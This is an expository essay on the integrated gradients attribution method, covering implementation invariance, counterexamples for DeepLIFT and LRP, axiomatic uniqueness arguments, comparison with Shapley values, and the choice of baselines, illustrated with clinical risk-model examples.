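Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance because the slopes of a function depend only on the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that Shapley values satisfy it too. So does the rule that divides the credit equally among the inputs.

Everything else about the explanation has to stay the same. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which extends the method to features that influence one another, requires both models to share a causal graph and the mechanisms linking the features. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* is invariant only if both runs use the same random draws.

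Health records raise a further problem, similar to the one with the embeddings of laboratory tests and their result bands. If we add a fixed vector to every embedding and have the next layer subtract it, the predictions stay the same, but the scores against a baseline of zeros can change. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the two networks are different functions of the embeddings, even though a doctor who sees only codes and risks would call them the same model.

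### Two networks that compute the same function

To show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) break the axiom, Sundararajan and colleagues compare the network $f$ above with

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The only difference is that $f$ subtracts 1 after the first ReLU and $g$ subtracts it before. If $x_1 \geq 1$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ both equal $x_1 - 1$, so the outputs agree. If $x_1 < 1$, the input to the final ReLU is negative in $f$ and zero or less in $g$, so both outputs are 0. The two networks therefore compute the same function.

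Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line connecting them, $x_1 = 3\alpha$ and $x_2 = \alpha$, and the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$, which stays at 0 until $\alpha = 0.5$. After that, the slope is 1 for $x_1$ and $-1$ for $x_2$, so the average slopes over the whole line are 0.5 and $-0.5$. Multiplying them by the distances from the baseline, 3 and 1, gives scores of 1.5 and $-0.5$. Both networks get these scores because the calculation depends only on the function they compute.

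| Method | Scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ in $f$ | Scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ in $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, -0.5 | 1.5, -0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, -0.5 | 2, -1 |
| LRP, as reported in 2017 | 1.5, -0.5 | 2, -1 |
| Gradient times input | 3, -1 | 3, -1 |

DeepLIFT replaces each unit's slope with a ratio, which is the change in the unit's output between baseline and input divided by the change in what it receives. It multiplies these ratios from layer to layer. In $f$, the final unit receives $-1$ at the baseline and 1 at the input, while its output goes from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 1/2. The other ratios are 1, so $x_1$ scores 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and $x_2$ scores $-1$ × 1/2 = $-0.5$. In $g$, the unit that receives $x_1 - 1$ goes from $-1$ to 2 and its output goes from 0 to 2, so its ratio is 2/3. The final unit receives 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, and its output also goes from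 0 to 1, so its ratio is 1. The scores are 3 × 2/3 = 2 for $x_1$ and $-1$ for $x_2$.

The chain rule lets us multiply slopes at a single point, but a ratio over a whole distance is an average slope, and a product of averages generally differs from the average of the products. In $g$, the number reaching the final unit falls from 0 to $-1/3$ and then climbs to 1, so the unit is off for half of the line. DeepLIFT uses only the two endpoints and misses the dip. Sundararajan and colleagues also write the failure as an inequality for a single chain of functions, but the ratios cancel in that case, so showing the failure takes an example with two inputs.

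The scores 2 and $-1$ are plausible on their own. We get them if we first raise $x_1$ to 3 and then raise $x_2$ to 1, and they add up to the change in output. But DeepLIFT gives different scores depending on where the network subtracts 1.

Which axiom LRP breaks depends on how it treats constant terms, such as the $-1$, when it divides credit among a unit's inputs. Its scores in the 2017 figure match a version that ignores these terms. In the version that Ancona and colleagues analyze, constant terms take a share of the credit, which makes LRP equivalent to gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on DeepLIFT, had already noted this equivalence. This version gives 3 and $-1$ for both networks, so it passes this test of invariance, but it breaks Sensitivity wherever the gradient vanishes.

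Two of DeepLIFT's three developers accept that it breaks implementation invariance. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), they explain that DeepLIFT gives up invariance for speed, since it needs no numerical integration, and they expect its results to differ only slightly between equivalent networks. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients usually agreed closely, except on networks that multiply signals together, such as the LSTM, a type of network for sequences. DeepLIFT can also lose completeness on these networks. Speed is probably a weak reason to accept these flaws in a hospital that explains one patient's prediction at a time, but it matters more for explaining millions of predictions.

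### Models that agree on every patient

Implementation invariance applies only to networks that give the same output for every input, including inputs that no patient could produce. Suppose a record stores the same laboratory value in two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$. One model outputs $x_1$, another outputs $x_2$, and a third outputs their average. The three models give identical scores for any real patient, but their scores differ for the impossible input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, so the axiom doesn't apply. For a patient with 1 in both columns and a baseline of 0 in both, integrated gradients gives the columns 1 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 1 for the second, and 0.5 each for the third. The attributions differ even though every point on the line from baseline to input is a possible patient, because each column's gradient measures the effect of changing that column without the other.

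This also makes the axiom hard to test on trained networks. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes a study that tested implementation invariance by training a model from several random starting points and comparing the most important features. Such models rarely compute exactly the same function, even if they are equally accurate, so differences in their attributions may reflect real differences between the models.

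Someone could also exploit the gap on purpose. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) shows that for any classifier, one can construct another that behaves the same on the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanations.

One response is to strengthen the axiom. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes that changing a model outside the region where the data lie should not greatly change its attributions. But this conflicts with the dummy axiom. The model that outputs $x_1$ ignores $x_2$, so completeness and the dummy axiom require scores of 1 and 0, while the model that outputs $x_2$ must get 0 and 1. No method can meet these requirements and also give the two models nearly the same scores. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) relaxes the dummy axiom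 instead, requiring a score of zero only if a feature is irrelevant to both the model and the distribution of the data.

The better choice depends on what the auditor wants to know. If one column might stop updating after a software change, the hospital needs to know which column its model uses, because the models would then behave differently. If the auditor wants to know which facts about the patient matter, dividing the credit between the two columns seems fairer, because they hold the same fact.

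### What happens inside the network

Because $f$ and $g$ get the same scores, the scores can't show where the network subtracts 1, or any other internal detail that could change without changing the network's function. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain networks through their internal parts, look for these details. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) argues that judging whether a network does its job requires taking it apart and working out what each component contributes.

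One can defend the axiom by arguing that a difference in wiring that never changes any output can never affect a patient. More internal detail also doesn't always make an explanation better. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a full record of the network's calculation is always available and amounts to a formal proof of the output, but is neither concise nor illuminating. The defense is strongest, though, for someone who knows the whole function. A hospital can test a model on only a limited number of patients, and knowing how the model works inside could help predict its output for the next one.

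Integrated gradients can provide both kinds of information. Lundstrom and colleagues build on earlier work that divides each feature's integrated-gradients score among the neurons of a layer. The neurons' shares depend on the wiring, but by the chain rule they add up to the feature's usual score, which doesn't depend on it. In a photograph of two traffic lights, the team ranked the neurons by their contribution to the scores around the right-hand light and switched off the top 1 percent. The model's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, and the attributions moved to the left-hand light. One photograph is weak evidence, but the result suggests that the ranking had found neurons tied to the right-hand light.

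## Is integrated gradients the only method that satisfies the axioms?

Sensitivity and implementation invariance rule out some methods, but many others satisfy both, including the rule that divides the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore added further axioms and argued that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients satisfies them all. Their argument relies on a theorem about cost sharing, and each of the argument's two steps has a gap. Later work closed the gaps, but with axioms that are easier to dispute than the originals.

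### Sharing a telephone bill

Suppose two departments share a telephone exchange. One uses 5 units of traffic and the other uses 1, and the cost is the cube of the total traffic, or 216. If the larger department is counted first, it adds 125 to the cost and the smaller one adds 91. If the smaller department is counted first, it adds 1 and the larger one adds 215. Each department's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two orders, which is 170 for the larger department and 46 for the smaller.

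In *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), Aumann and Shapley extended this idea to games with infinitely many players, each negligible. Here, every tiny unit of traffic counts as a player. In effect, both departments' traffic grows in proportion from zero to its final level, and each department pays the cost its own traffic adds along the way. The price is 36 per unit, so the departments pay 180 and 36. Billera, Heath and Raanan turned the theory into a pricing rule, as *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) recounts, and in 1978 they applied it to internal telephone billing.

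Integrated gradients is the same calculation with a network's output in place of the cost, features in place of demands, and the baseline in place of zero demand. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares the two methods on this cube and explains how they are related. If we cut each feature into $m$ equal pieces and compute the Shapley value with every piece as a separate player, the features' shares are 170 and 46 for $m = 1$, 175 and 41 for $m = 2$, and 179 and 37 for $m = 10$. As $m$ grows, the shares approach the 180 and 36 of integrated gradients.

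### Every route gives a different method

A path method adds up gradients along some route $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input:

$$A_i^\gamma(x, x', F) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

At each point, the formula multiplies the slope for feature $i$ by that feature's speed, so a feature gets credit only for changes in output that happen while it moves. On the straight line the speed is always $x_i - x'_i$, which gives integrated gradients.

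The choice of route can change the explanation a lot. The earlier patient with raised creatinine and lactate had a risk of 0.500, against 0.047 for the average patient:

| Route from the average patient | Creatinine | Lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine rises first | 0.072 | 0.381 |
| Lactate rises first | 0.231 | 0.222 |
| Both rise together (integrated gradients) | 0.151 | 0.302 |
| Average of the first two routes (Shapley value) | 0.151 | 0.301 |

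If lactate rises first, creatinine gets the larger score, even though lactate has twice the weight in the model. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value happen to give almost identical scores in this example.

The routes give different scores only because the features interact. In this model the interaction comes from the sigmoid. For the logit, $-3 + c + 2l$, every route gives scores of 1 and 2. If the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, every path method gives each feature a score equal to the change in its own term. The dispute about uniqueness is therefore about how to share the credit for interactions.

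### The argument of 2017

The argument needs two more axioms. One is linearity, from the previous section, which in symbols is

$$A(x, x', aF + bG) = a\,A(x, x', F) + b\,A(x, x', G)$$

Linearity requires that if a hospital averages the risks from two models, the scores for the average risk are the averages of the two models' scores. This requirement excludes the rule that divides credit equally. With a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3), that rule gives scores of (1, 0) for the model $x_1$ and (0, 3) for the model $x_2$. The scores for the model $x_1 + x_2$ must therefore be their sum, (1, 3), but equal division gives (2, 2).

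Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output, as in $x_1 x_2$. Symmetry preservation requires symmetric features to get the same score if they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues then argue in two steps:

1. Path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance.
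2. Among path methods, only the straight line preserves symmetry.

For step 1, they cite a theorem from Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004) that represents cost-sharing methods as sums of path methods.

An example in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows the idea behind step 2. For the function $x_1 x_2$ and any rising curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score of $x_1$ is the area of the unit square under the curve, and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. On the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$, these are 1/3 and 2/3, although the features are symmetric. A curve that crosses the diagonal could still split the square into equal areas, so the proof uses a function that changes only over a stretch where the curve stays on one side of the diagonal.

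An average of several path methods also satisfies the axioms in step 1, and some of these averages preserve symmetry too. The Shapley value is one of them, because it averages over every order of switching the features, and each order is a path. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this exception in the same paper as their uniqueness claim.

### Networks are not cost functions

Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's share of the cost is negative. Both assumptions are reasonable for telephone bills, but a network's output can fall when a feature rises, and completeness then requires some scores to be negative.

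Lundstrom and colleagues show that step 1 is false without these assumptions. Their counterexample computes scores for $x_1 x_2$ along the detour from the previous section, (0, 0) to (0, 1) to (1, 1) to (1, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1 while $x_1$ moves and falls back to 0 while $x_2$ returns, so the scores are 1 and -1. The detour satisfies all the axioms in step 1. But every monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) keeps $x_2$ at zero and gives both features a score of zero, so no average of monotone paths can produce the detour's scores.

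Adding Sensitivity does not help, even though it excludes this particular detour. Another of their examples goes once around the rectangle that has the baseline and the input at opposite corners, then takes the straight line between them. If a feature has the same value at both ends, the rectangle has no width in that direction and the feature never moves, so Sensitivity holds. For the function $x_1 x_2^2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), this path gives

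$$\left(-\tfrac{2}{3},\ \tfrac{5}{3}\right), \quad\text{while the straight line gives}\quad \left(\tfrac{1}{3},\ \tfrac{2}{3}\right).$$

$x_1$ gets a negative score even though $x_1$ has risen and the output never falls when $x_1$ rises. In a risk model, a doctor would read a harmful finding as a protective one.

Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. They prove that for smooth models, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and this new axiom are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along the kinks.

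The proof turns a network into a cost function. For example, if the slope for a feature never goes below -5, adding 5 times that feature to the output gives a function that never falls as the feature rises. Non-decreasing positivity guarantees non-negative scores for the new function, so Friedman's theorem applies to it. Linearity then lets us subtract the added term's scores to get those of the original network.

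Non-decreasing positivity seems hard to object to. If no step from the average patient toward this patient lowers the risk, none of her findings should appear protective. But the axiom restores only step 1 and still leaves a large class of methods, including the rule that always raises creatinine first and the rule that always raises lactate first.

Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the original axioms, without non-decreasing positivity, also allow methods that are not averages over paths. Some later papers still overstate which methods satisfy the original axioms. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), for example, repeats the claim that every path method satisfies Sensitivity, but the detour in the previous section is a counterexample.

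### Symmetry rarely applies

Step 2 has a different problem, which is that symmetry preservation restricts the path only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. Lerma and Lucas point out that a method can use a straight line in those cases and any other path in the rest.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, has a simple example for features between 0 and 1:

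$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

The method preserves symmetry because features that cover the same distance move together. Its scores can still differ from those of integrated gradients, because features that cover different distances follow different schedules. For the function $x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.5), the method gives 0.4 to $x_1$ and 0.1 to $x_2$, while integrated gradients gives 0.25 to each.

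The obvious way to strengthen the axiom is to require that when two symmetric features swap values in both the input and the baseline, their scores swap too. This still doesn't single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn meet the requirement with a path that turns a corner for one particular pair of baseline and input and follows the mirror image of that route for the swapped pair. The path is straight for every other pair.

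These paths are artificial, and Lerma and Lucas see no reason to use them instead of the straight line, which is simpler. But researchers have proposed other paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses a path that adapts to the model and argues that this path preserves symmetry, because symmetric features with equal values stay equal along it. *Causal Integrated Gradients* also satisfies linearity, completeness and symmetry preservation, given some conditions on its causal graph.

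The axiom probably almost never applies to a clinical risk model. It applies only if the trained network treats two laboratory values in exactly the same way and the patient has exactly the same standardised result on both.

### Four ways to single out the straight line

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of premises that only integrated gradients satisfies. Each set includes at least one axiom that the 2017 argument did not use.

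| Distinctive axioms | Other premises | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance | The method follows a single monotone path | Smooth and ReLU networks |
| Proportionality and affine scale invariance | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity | Smooth and ReLU networks |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom, and for ReLU networks also non-decreasing positivity | Smooth and ReLU networks |
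| Rule for monomials | Linearity, and scores that converge along with Taylor approximations | Smooth functions |

Affine scale invariance requires that scores not depend on the units. Suppose a patient has a temperature of 39°C, the baseline is 37°C, and the risk rises by 0.09 per degree. The score is 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. In Fahrenheit, the difference is 3.6 degrees and the slope is 0.05, so the score is again 0.18. For any change of units $T$ that multiplies one feature by a non-zero constant and adds another constant, the axiom says

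$$A(x, x', F) = A\big(T(x), T(x'), F \circ T^{-1}\big),$$

where $F \circ T^{-1}$ is the same model adjusted to accept the new units.

The path with the varying exponent violates this. If we measure $x_2$ in units half as large, its value changes from 0.5 to 1, so both features cover the same distance and the scores change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each.

Affine scale invariance makes symmetry apply much more widely, because it lets us choose units for every feature that differs from the baseline so that its baseline value is 0 and its input value is 1. Any two of these features then have equal values at both ends of the path, so symmetry forces them to move together, and the path is straight. It stays straight when we convert back to the original units.

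This proof still depends on the premise that the method uses a single path, because the Shapley value also satisfies both axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the premise on the grounds that using several paths takes more computation. That is a good practical reason to choose integrated gradients, but it has nothing to do with whether the credit is fair.

Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. In the telephone example, integrated gradients splits the cost 5 to 1, the same ratio as the traffic, while the Shapley value splits it about 3.7 to 1. The axiom makes sense if a patient takes 5 milligrams of a drug from one prescription and 1 milligram of it from another. It is less compelling if the network adds creatinine and lactate, which are different kinds of quantities.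 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models.

Sundararajan and Najmi used proportionality in 2020 to claim that integrated gradients was unique, relying on results about cost functions, as the 2017 argument had. Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in both arguments and closed it the same way, with non-decreasing positivity.

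Symmetric monotonicity compares scores per unit of change. If $F$ is never steeper in feature $i$ than $G$ is in feature $j$, anywhere between the baseline and the input, then

$$\frac{A_i(x, x', F)}{x_i - x'_i} \le \frac{A_j(x, x', G)}{x_j - x'_j},$$

and a feature that does not differ from the baseline gets zero. The cube in the telephone example has the same slope in both features at every point, so the two scores per unit must be equal. Integrated gradients gives 36 and 36. The Shapley value gives 34 and 46, so it violates the axiom.

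The rule for monomials specifies the scores for products of powers of the inputs, with each input measured from the baseline. If the function is $x_1^{100} x_2$ and the baseline is zero, $x_1$ must get 100/101 of the output and $x_2$ the other 1/101. The rule extends to other smooth functions through their Taylor approximations, which are sums of such products. For ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the scores are the limit of the scores for smooth approximations of the network, provided the line mostly avoids the kinks. This seems the least persuasive of the four results as an independent argument for the method, because its main premise is already the answer that integrated gradients gives for a large family of functions.

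*Interpretability*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a different axiom for the inner layers of a network. We can describe a layer's activity in many coordinate systems. Under the axiom, if we rotate the axes until all the activity lies along one of them, that axis should get the entire score. The proof sketch also relies on Friedman's theorem, so it needs non-decreasing positivity or something similar. The axiom has little appeal for laboratory values, since nobody measures a rotated mixture of creatinine and lactate. It makes more sense for embeddings, whose individual coordinates have no meaning of their own.

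### Where the Shapley value gives a different answer

The choice between integrated gradients and the Shapley value matters most when features interact strongly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is always smaller than $x_2$, so the output rises only because $x_1$ rises. Integrated gradients therefore gives scores of (1, 0).

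For the Shapley value, switching either feature alone leaves the minimum at 0, and the output reaches 1 only when the other one switches too. Whichever feature comes last gets all the credit, so each averages 1/2. (Sundararajan and Najmi report 2.5 and -1.5 for the same function at (5, 1), but this is a mistake, and the Shapley value there is also 1/2 each.)

Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". I think the better answer depends on the question. Small changes to $x_2$ would not affect the output, so $x_1$ is the feature to change to raise the output. But both features are necessary, because setting either to zero brings the output to zero.

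The product $x_1^{100} x_2$ shows the same difference. At (2, 2), with baseline (0, 0), the output is $2^{101}$. Along the straight line, the share of $x_1$ is

$$\int_0^1 100\,t^{100}\,dt = \frac{100}{101},$$

and $x_2$ gets the remaining 1/101. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, because the product is zero until both have switched. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, given the form of the function. A 1 percent increase in $x_1$ does multiply the output by about 2.7, while the same increase in $x_2$ raises it by only 1 percent. But if each feature were a condition that is either present or absent, the powers would be irrelevant and the equal split would be reasonable.

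The Shapley value is also harder to compute for images. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which is too many to try every order, and following even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Those runs use mixtures of the baseline and the input, some of which may look like nothing in the training data. But integrated gradients requires gradients, so it does not work for models built from decision trees, while the Shapley value does.

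### What uniqueness would prove

Anyone who accepts the premises of a uniqueness theorem has to accept the method, so the theorem is useful for finding out which premises people disagree about. Someone who prefers to attribute 1/2 to each input of the minimum function can keep completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry and affine scale invariance, but has to give up proportionality and symmetric monotonicity.

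Other methods have uniqueness theorems too, so having one does not show that integrated gradients is the best method. Sundararajan and Najmi give a list of axioms for integrated gradients and another for the Shapley value, which differs only in having demand monotonicity in place of proportionality. Demand monotonicity means that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers that feature's score either.

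Integrated gradients violates demand monotonicity, which could confuse a doctor. Suppose a risk score equals $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is zero, and $x_2$ stays at 1. If $x_1$ rises from 0.9 on Monday to 1.1 on Tuesday, the score rises from 0.9 to 1, but the attribution to $x_1$ falls from 0.9 to 0.

| | Output | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.9 | 0.9, 0 | 0.45, 0.45 |
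| Tuesday | 1.0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The first finding has worsened and the risk has risen, but the finding's score has dropped from 0.9 to zero. The score jumps because the line from baseline to input shifts from one side of a kink to the other. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in networks with ReLU or maximum units, small changes in the input can cause disproportionately large changes in the scores. They can bound the change in the scores if the gradient changes at a limited rate.

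The theorems also don't determine which baseline to use. The scores depend on the baseline, so the theorems can't settle whether age or lactate was the main reason for the 80-year-old's risk in the first example, even though the model was linear and every path method agreed for a given baseline. The Shapley value has a similar problem. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that researchers have cited its uniqueness to support several versions that represent missing features differently and give different answers. In a linear model of diabetes progression, one version gave non-zero scores to seven features that the model did not use.

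One could also reject completeness, an axiom that all these theorems share. A reader who commented on Apollo Research's post doubted that completeness was worth wanting. Apollo Research replied, with little confidence, that scores need some kind of normalisation.

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and that the less common axioms indicate where integrated gradients is the right choice. That seems correct to me, and it means the choice should depend on what the scores are for. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a forbidden feature needs a method that gives a non-zero score to every feature that affected the prediction. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives $x_2$ a score of zero, although replacing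 $x_2$ with its baseline value would reduce the output from 1 to 0. For this auditor, the axioms that make integrated gradients unique are a reason to use a different method, or at least to check the zeros by changing the features directly.

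## How do the baseline and the path change the answer?

A feature that equals its baseline value always gets a score of zero, which can hide the main reason for a prediction. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the label "killer whale". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also describes a hypothetical patient with a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal, and a model that has correctly learned that very low values are dangerous. With a baseline of all zeros, her blood sugar gets a score of zero, even though it is the reason for her high risk.

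Some zero attributions are deliberate, because a feature that carries no information shouldn't get credit. The example goes wrong because the baseline uses 0 to represent missing information, while the model treats 0 as a real, extreme value.

The earlier patient, with creatinine and lactate both one standard deviation above average, has a risk of 0.500. Here are her scores against three baselines:

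| Baseline (creatinine, lactate) | Risk at baseline | Creatinine's score | Lactate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the average patient | 0.047 | 0.151 | 0.302 |
| (0, 1), a patient with the same lactate | 0.269 | 0.231 | 0 |
| (0, 2), a patient with a higher lactate | 0.731 | 0.231 | -0.462 |

Lactate gets zero attribution in the second row, although it has twice creatinine's weight in the model. In the third row, her raised lactate looks protective because it is lower than the other patient's. All three explanations are correct, but a doctor who didn't know the baseline would misread at least two of them.

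### What the usual baselines compare

| Baseline | What the scores explain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | The difference from a black image, a silent signal or (with standardised features) the average case | Zero can be a real and extreme value |
| Mean or median of each feature | The departure from typical values | The combination may never occur |
| Blurred copy of the image | What the fine detail adds | Smooth regions get little credit |
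| Random noise | The difference from an input without structure | The scores change with each draw |
| Farthest possible input | The difference from an opposite extreme | It contains a lot of information about the input |
| Real cases | The average difference from those cases | Positive and negative differences can cancel |

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that a baseline set to the mean may describe a state that never occurs in reality, which is common when there are many features. If a record codes a diagnosis as 0 or 1 and 30 percent of patients have it, the mean is 0.3, a value no patient can have. A baseline of zero can be just as meaningless. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) give the example of a feature that numbers four categories from 0 to 3, where 0 is simply the first category.

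Random noise can be a useful baseline if it preserves some properties of the data and destroys others. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) explains a model that detects depression from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It uses two baselines, a flat line at zero and random noise with the mean and variance of the training data. The flat line represents no signal. The noise has roughly the same strength as a real recording but no pattern over time, so using it as the baseline attributes more of the prediction to the recording's pattern.

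### Averaging over many baselines

If no single case is the right comparison, we can average the scores over many. Expected gradients does this with baselines drawn from a distribution $D$, usually the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $U(0,1)$ means that every position on the line is equally likely. The software repeatedly draws one baseline and one position, computes the gradient there, and averages the results, so it doesn't need to follow the whole line for every baseline. The scores add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines. For the same number of gradients, however, this sum is less accurate than with a single baseline, because the method samples both the baselines and the positions.

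Suppose half of the baselines are the average patient and half are the patient with a lactate of 1. Our patient's scores are the averages of the first two rows of the table, 0.191 for creatinine and 0.151 for lactate. Creatinine is now the main reason for her risk, although lactate was when we used the average patient alone. If instead half of the baselines are the average patient and half have a lactate of 2, lactate gets -0.080. Its positive score against the first baseline and its negative score against the second partly cancel, as happened with the time of day in the bicycle rentals. It therefore makes sense to keep the separate scores and look at their spread.

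Averaging scores over baselines works poorly when each baseline is the input plus Gaussian noise, a popular choice in some studies. In a linear model, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its input and baseline values. Because the noise is centred on the input, these differences average to zero, and so does every feature's score, however large its weight. In a nonlinear model, any nonzero average comes from the curvature of the function around the input, which people rarely want to know.

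### Which baselines do best in tests?

The usual test removes the features with the highest scores and measures how much the prediction worsens. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* did this with 1,000 correctly classified photographs, replacing pixels with the mean or with a blurred version. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did just as well when the test also removed pixels by blurring, but this is little evidence about which baseline is better, because the baseline and the test both represent missing information by blurring. When the study instead removed a box around the centre of the highlighted region, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores.

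Haug and colleagues ran a similar test on five tabular datasets on human movement, card fraud, crime, spam and reoffending. They replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured the drop in the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the true-positive rate. They tried six baselines with integrated gradients and three other methods. No baseline was best in every case. On average, constant, blurred, Gaussian and data-drawn baselines did well, while uniform noise and the baseline farthest from the input often did little or no better than a random baseline.

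Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise, which had done well on photographs, fails on tabular data because it produces combinations of values unlike any real case. They had standardised the continuous features, so the good result for the constant baseline doesn't support using zeros with raw laboratory values. Their networks had only one hidden layer, so it is unclear how far the findings extend to deep models.

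More recent results suggest that the best baseline also depends on the network. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tried twelve baselines with their own variant of the method on two image classifiers and measured how well the highlighted region overlapped the object in the photograph. Compared with a black baseline, uniform noise reduced the overlap by 31 percent on one network but gave the best overlap of all twelve on the other. Gaussian noise reduced it by three quarters on the first network and hardly changed it on the second. Plain colours gave results close to black on most measures, but the variant does not multiply slopes by $x_i - x'_i$, so ordinary integrated gradients may well be more sensitive to the baseline's colour.

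One could also use a test to choose the baselines. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) combines black, white, median and background-coloured baselines with random ones, and gives more weight to those with a higher fitness score. This may improve benchmark results, but the comparison then means something different from one input to the next.

### Choosing the baseline by its prediction

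All these baselines start from an idea of what a neutral input looks like. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that the baseline should instead be an input for which the network doesn't prefer any class. Their algorithm searches for inputs on the decision boundary and selects one as the baseline for each case. They want the sign of a score to have a clear meaning, such as whether a larger hippocampus in the brain counts towards health or Alzheimer's disease. So far they have tested the algorithm only on synthetic data.

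A baseline on the decision boundary suits a classifier with two equally common classes, but is less suitable for a model of a rare outcome, where a risk of 0.5 is far from neutral. Our patient's risk is exactly 0.500, so she is on the boundary. If the baseline were the nearest point on the boundary, all of her scores would be zero, although her risk is more than ten times the average patient's.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses the same notion of neutrality but doesn't fix a baseline in advance. The method starts at the input and changes it in small steps until the network gives every class about the same probability, then adds up the gradients along that path. On six image classifiers, it clearly improved one measure of quality and was competitive on the others. Martino and Tschiatschek note that other target predictions may be more appropriate in some fields. For a clinical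 risk model, the target could be the average risk. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output where the search ends, so one has to inspect that endpoint to know what the input was compared with.

### When the output is flat along the whole line

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, object that integrated gradients can miss a feature completely. Their example is

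$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

with baseline (-1, -1) and input (0, 0). The number inside the ReLU rises from -4 to -2 along the line, so the output and both slopes are zero throughout, and both features get zero. Yet raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would increase the output to 0.1.

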